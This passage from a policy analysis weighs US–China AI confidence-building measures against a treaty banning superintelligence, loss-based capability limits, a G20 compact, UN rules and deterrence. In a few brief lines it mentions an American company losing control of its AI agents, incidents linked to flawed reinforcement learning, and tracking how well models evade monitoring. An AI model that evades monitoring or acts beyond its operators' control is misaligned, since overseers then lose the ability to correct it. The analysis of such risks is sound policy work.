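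Chinese officials' statements about their strategy partly fit this view. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's advantage lay in its factories and its many uses for AI, not in building the largest model. But China's leading developers want to build very powerful systems too. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence. Talk of an AI race is also no longer only American. A July commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described the race as shifting to "more specific and hard-fought fronts".

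China may also be holding back because it lacks chips, in which case its restraint would be a poor guide to what it would do with more of them. The evidence is probably enough to rule out a Chinese crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, but not enough to show that Beijing would let the United States reach superintelligence alone. Rendall and colleagues worry that China will start racing if it becomes convinced that America is.

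Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Trump says the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. China's position is less definite. On September 14, a reporter asked its foreign ministry about calls from American AI executives to slow frontier model development. The spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and vicious competition but took no position on slowing down, Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had paired his proposed slowdown with measures to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as on safety. A slowdown without those measures would be a better test of what China wants, but Washington has shown no sign of offering one.

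### Which areas are most exposed

The five mechanisms threaten the four candidate areas to different degrees. The table gives the most serious threat to each.

| Area | Most serious threat | How it could undo cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear and other military decisions | Fear that the rival is arming | A side that expects a faster attack gives its officers less time to think |
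| Warnings about AI incidents | Issue linkage | One side stops answering during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips |
| Keeping AI from criminals and terrorists | Technology that outruns agreements | Dangerous abilities reach downloadable models before the two sides agree on safeguards |
| Joint research and testing | The prize of a decisive lead | Each side withholds work that might help its rival catch up |

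Fear threatens promises about military AI in an unusual way, because it can lead a government to weaken a promise without breaking it. If Chinese commanders believed that American AI could find their mobile missiles, they might give officers less time to question a warning. A person would still make the decision, so a promise of human control over nuclear weapons would not be broken. The other mechanisms matter less here, because such a promise is easy to keep and the Lima statement was made during a dispute over Taiwan.

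Suspending an incident channel is easy and visible, which makes it an attractive form of protest. Giving technical staff standing permission to use the channel would make suspension harder, because someone senior would have to decide to stop it. Domestic politics is a lesser threat while the channel is quiet, but it would become a serious one as soon as a president had to admit to Beijing that an American company had lost control of its AI agents.

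The dispute over copying AI models complicates cooperation against criminals and terrorists. Companies that distil American models leave much the same warning signs as these groups, such as the use of relay services. An American official who told China how to recognise a terrorist's account might also help a Chinese developer disguise its own. Distilled models can lack the safeguards of the models they copy, as Anthropic has warned, so the two governments have a shared reason to discuss distillation. But such talks would be hard while one accuses the other of tolerating theft.

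Joint research faces the widest range of threats. The largest is the race for a decisive lead, because even a useful safety method might save a rival months of work. Members of Congress could attack almost any project that brought American and Chinese engineers together. The June order to Anthropic treated access to a model as an export. If Washington applied the same reasoning to other companies, a Chinese scientist might need an American licence just to test a model. Work on open-weight models avoids most of these problems.

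## Small steps compared with a comprehensive agreement

If competition can undo small agreements this easily, governments could either expect less of them or seek an agreement strong enough to restrain the competition. Some experts want US–China talks that never become a negotiation. Others want a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence, and a third group would rather rely on an American lead or on threats.

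### Talks without a bargain

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how they reduce those risks. The two countries would not trade concessions. They would not discuss chip controls or Chinese access to American models, and the United States would not press China to give up open-weight models.

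The advantage of this approach is that each government takes a precaution because it considers it worthwhile, so there is no commitment to cheat on, and a government loses little if its rival does not follow. MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. In their view, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each would have kept humans in charge of these weapons anyway.

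For the same reason, the talks could not produce any precaution that a country would take only if its rival did too. For example, both countries might accept a three-month safety delay before each new model, but only if the other also observed it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, therefore wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might follow once the talks have restored some trust. But they also advise the two governments not to aim even for shared norms, so it is hard to see how the talks would lead to red lines.

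The column in The Korea Times has a slightly different aim, which it calls mutual visibility. Each government would learn what the other fears from AI and how it is responding, without either having to trust the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the column, warns that leaders without this knowledge will assume their rival is sacrificing safety to win. That assumption could be wrong. For example, an American official who watched only model releases would miss that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025.

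Learning more about a rival's AI development reassures people only if the truth is better than they imagined. A Chinese official who studied the Hugging Face break-in closely might become more worried about American companies, and an American who learned how few Chinese developers publish safety results might become more worried about China.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed alternative comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and want to halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades.

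The United States and China would run the agreement through a small executive council and persuade or pressure other countries to join. Its main limits would be on the computing used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology report, says Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, but that could still be up to 100 times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

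Governments would look for AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities, because there is not yet a reliable way to monitor chip use through the chips themselves.

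A group of 16 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second but running at 40% of that speed, would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the banned level. Someone who secretly linked 100 such groups could reach the banned level in 18 days, so inspectors could safely miss a few hidden chips but not a few thousand.

The draft would also ban research on better training methods for general AI. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, a trend that would steadily weaken any fixed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, since a researcher can work out a new method without using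 many chips.

A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force.

The argument for acting quickly depends largely on that threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model. Eleven years passed between the voluntary notices of Helsinki and the compulsory inspections of Stockholm. If the trend lasted that long, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need fewer than 10²¹, and the 16 chips could train it in about a day. The trend may not last 11 years, but even a shorter delay would make monitoring much harder. Scher and colleagues add that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control every use of it.

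Yet the path they sketch towards the treaty begins with confidence-building:

1. The two presidents issue a declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure channels. The governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
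3. They negotiate the ban and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path, not a recommendation. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of small steps could both follow it next year, though they disagree about how quickly the rest has to follow. So far the United States and China have the Lima statement and a promised incident channel, which cover small parts of the first two stages. They have not promised to refrain from cyberattacks or to announce training runs.

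The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead and both countries to let inspectors into buildings that hold many other secrets. Leaders would have little reason to accept these terms unless they were already convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected strong institutions to grow out of weaker ones. Countries would regulate their own developers first. An international agency would then check those rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Belfield thought the early rules would create pressure to close loopholes, and pointed out that governments had already begun regulating.

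Part of that beginning is gone, because the American rules came from the Biden order that Trump rescinded. They applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield expected that threshold to rise over time, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below 10²⁶. Access to chips will also become a weaker incentive if China learns to make enough good ones itself.

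### Limits on capability

Two essays from OpenAI propose limiting what models can do instead of how much computing they use. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The measure, called loss, is:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and lower figures mean better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test. A recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

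Pachocki expects further surprising abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could raise those limits as safety methods improve. Their best argument is that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors had similar standards.

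Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but doubted its use of loss as the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
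|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss figures look worse without weakening their models. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they might instead do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

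Even after agreeing on a measure, the parties would still have to decide who checks it. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's proposal had not specified the milestone or who would verify it. American companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on how to reduce that risk.

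Neither OpenAI essay explains how Chinese developers would come to accept the limits. Loss would be fairly easy to check for many of their models, because anyone can measure it if the developer publishes the version from before reinforcement learning. American companies keep most of their models closed, so Beijing would have to rely on the companies' figures or on an auditor.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a three-step plan that would bring in China last, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees at each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and a pace, and afterwards their governments would approach the rest of the world. This order is practical because the American companies are ahead and already talk to each other. But the Chinese newspaper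 Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome limits that American companies have already agreed on.

### Britain's compact and China's preference for the United Nations

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

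- humans stay in control of AI systems and can intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent experts assess how companies manage those risks
- AI benefits the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The compact would include countries outside the US–China dialogue, and the summit date gives officials a deadline.

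The United States may not sign the compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States also did not attend the 2025 G20 summit, whose declaration called for "human-centered" AI, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Few people know what form the compact will take, and one person familiar with the British discussions compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", according to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos. Such a coalition could agree on common tests without the American and Chinese governments, but they oversee most of the companies whose models need testing.

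China prefers to work through the United Nations and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The fullest argument for a UN-centred system appears in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a Chinese-led team wrote with some foreign experts. It proposes that the General Assembly authorise a body to set standards, oversee how countries apply them and gradually make them binding. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend a risky experiment or stop a model's deployment.

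The team argues that because AI crosses borders, rules written by a few countries expose the others to risks they had no say in. It also complains that bilateral agreements weaken common rules, even though Beijing holds its own talks with Washington. China may want both direct talks about urgent dangers and a larger forum for rules, where it can count on more support.

A body with nearly 200 members would be slow, and a few of them could obstruct it, as Russia did at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a council that starts with two members so that it can change the rules quickly, but other countries would have to follow a treaty that Washington and Beijing controlled.

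### Relying on a lead or on deterrence

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States extend its lead over China to gain more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. They also recommend developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy, so they see the lead partly as a way to get a better agreement.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* goes further and argues that the United States could slow down without any deal, because Chinese developers learn a lot by following American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, and think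 a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could take some precautions now and negotiate later. But a weaker rival may not want to negotiate. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles only when it had roughly caught up with the United States, and China still cites its smaller arsenal as a reason not to accept nuclear limits. China might also respond to a growing American lead by speeding up its own AI development.

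In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". They expect that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. No government could count on winning the race, so each would have less reason to run it. This deterrence does not require governments to trust each other, and the three think it already describes the situation fairly well.

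It is hard to know when to attack, because AI improves gradually, unlike a missile launch, and a rival can only guess how close a project is to dominance. If a government thought that losing the race would be 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking, a 5% chance that the rival was about to win would justify an attack. An exaggerated intelligence report could convince it that the chance was that high. Deterrence would therefore be safer if each side could see roughly what the other was building and could call the other when something went wrong, which are two of the main purposes of confidence-building measures.

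### Do small steps lead to larger agreements?

During the Cold War, some small steps led to larger ones, while others may have taken the place of larger ones. The voluntary notices of military exercises agreed at Helsinki led to inspections under the Stockholm agreement and stricter rules under the Vienna one, although a change of Soviet leadership explains much of the progress.

The 1963 test ban, which left out underground tests, is a less encouraging example. The treaty removed most of the radioactive fallout that had caused much of the public opposition to testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a ban on all tests until 1996, and that ban has not entered into force. However, the 1963 talks on a full ban had failed over inspections, so the alternative may have been no treaty at all.

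A small agreement is more likely to replace a larger one if it satisfies the people who were demanding action. For example, an AI hotline could convince voters and legislators that the two presidents had dealt with the danger. A small agreement is more likely to lead to a larger one if it produces something the larger one needs, such as a tested way to measure computing.

Delay matters even if small steps do help. Suppose a direct attempt at a treaty has a 10% chance of success and takes two years, while building up to it has a 30% chance and takes six. If there is a chance h each year that AI becomes too dangerous or too widespread for a treaty to help, building up is better when:

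0.3(1 − h)⁶ > 0.1(1 − h)²

With these invented numbers, the slower path is better as long as h is below about 24% a year. Starting small therefore makes sense for someone who puts the danger at 10% a year, but not for someone who puts it at 40%. Much of the dispute between incrementalists and treaty advocates is about this number, which nobody knows.

The calculation also assumes that governments have to choose between small steps and a comprehensive agreement, but they could exchange test methods while preparing a treaty, as Scher and colleagues suggest. The two efforts would conflict mainly if officials used the smaller talks as a reason to delay the larger ones, or if a proposal for a ban frightened one side away from the smaller talks.

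### What each position predicts

By the end of 2028, events should have made some of these positions more believable than others.

| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Experts keep meeting through a quarrel over chips or Taiwan, and one country improves its tests as a result | The meetings continue but change nothing |
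| Mutual visibility | Officials describe the rival's safety work more accurately and fear it less | Better information makes them more alarmed |
| Early treaty | Small measures do not slow the race, and monitoring gets harder each year | The two governments start announcing large training runs to each other within two years |
| Capability limits | A company holds back a finished model because of a shared limit | Companies change the measure whenever they approach the limit |
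| Manchester Compact | The United States and China sign, and outside experts gain access to their developers | Only countries without frontier models accept real duties |
| UN-centred rules | Leading developers follow standards that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote alone | Membership grows but the developers ignore it |
| American lead | The gap widens and China offers more in negotiations | China catches up, or refuses to negotiate while it is behind |
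| Deterrence | Governments avoid the most ambitious projects for fear of sabotage | The projects go ahead anyway, or sabotage starts a wider conflict |

Several of these outcomes could have more than one cause. If China made a large concession in 2028, supporters of keeping an American lead in AI would credit American strength, and supporters of dialogue would credit two years of meetings. The timing would help show which explanation was right. A concession soon after a joint test of verification methods would suggest that dialogue mattered more, while one that followed new chip controls would suggest that American strength did. If a serious AI accident happened just before the concession, it would be hard to credit either.

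Advance notice of training runs would be an especially informative sign of whether the dialogue is leading to a larger agreement. Such notice goes beyond the exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, belongs to the second stage of the treaty path, and would require each government to tell its rival something it would rather keep secret. If the two governments have met many times by the end of 2028 and neither has proposed it, the dialogue has probably become a substitute for a larger agreement.
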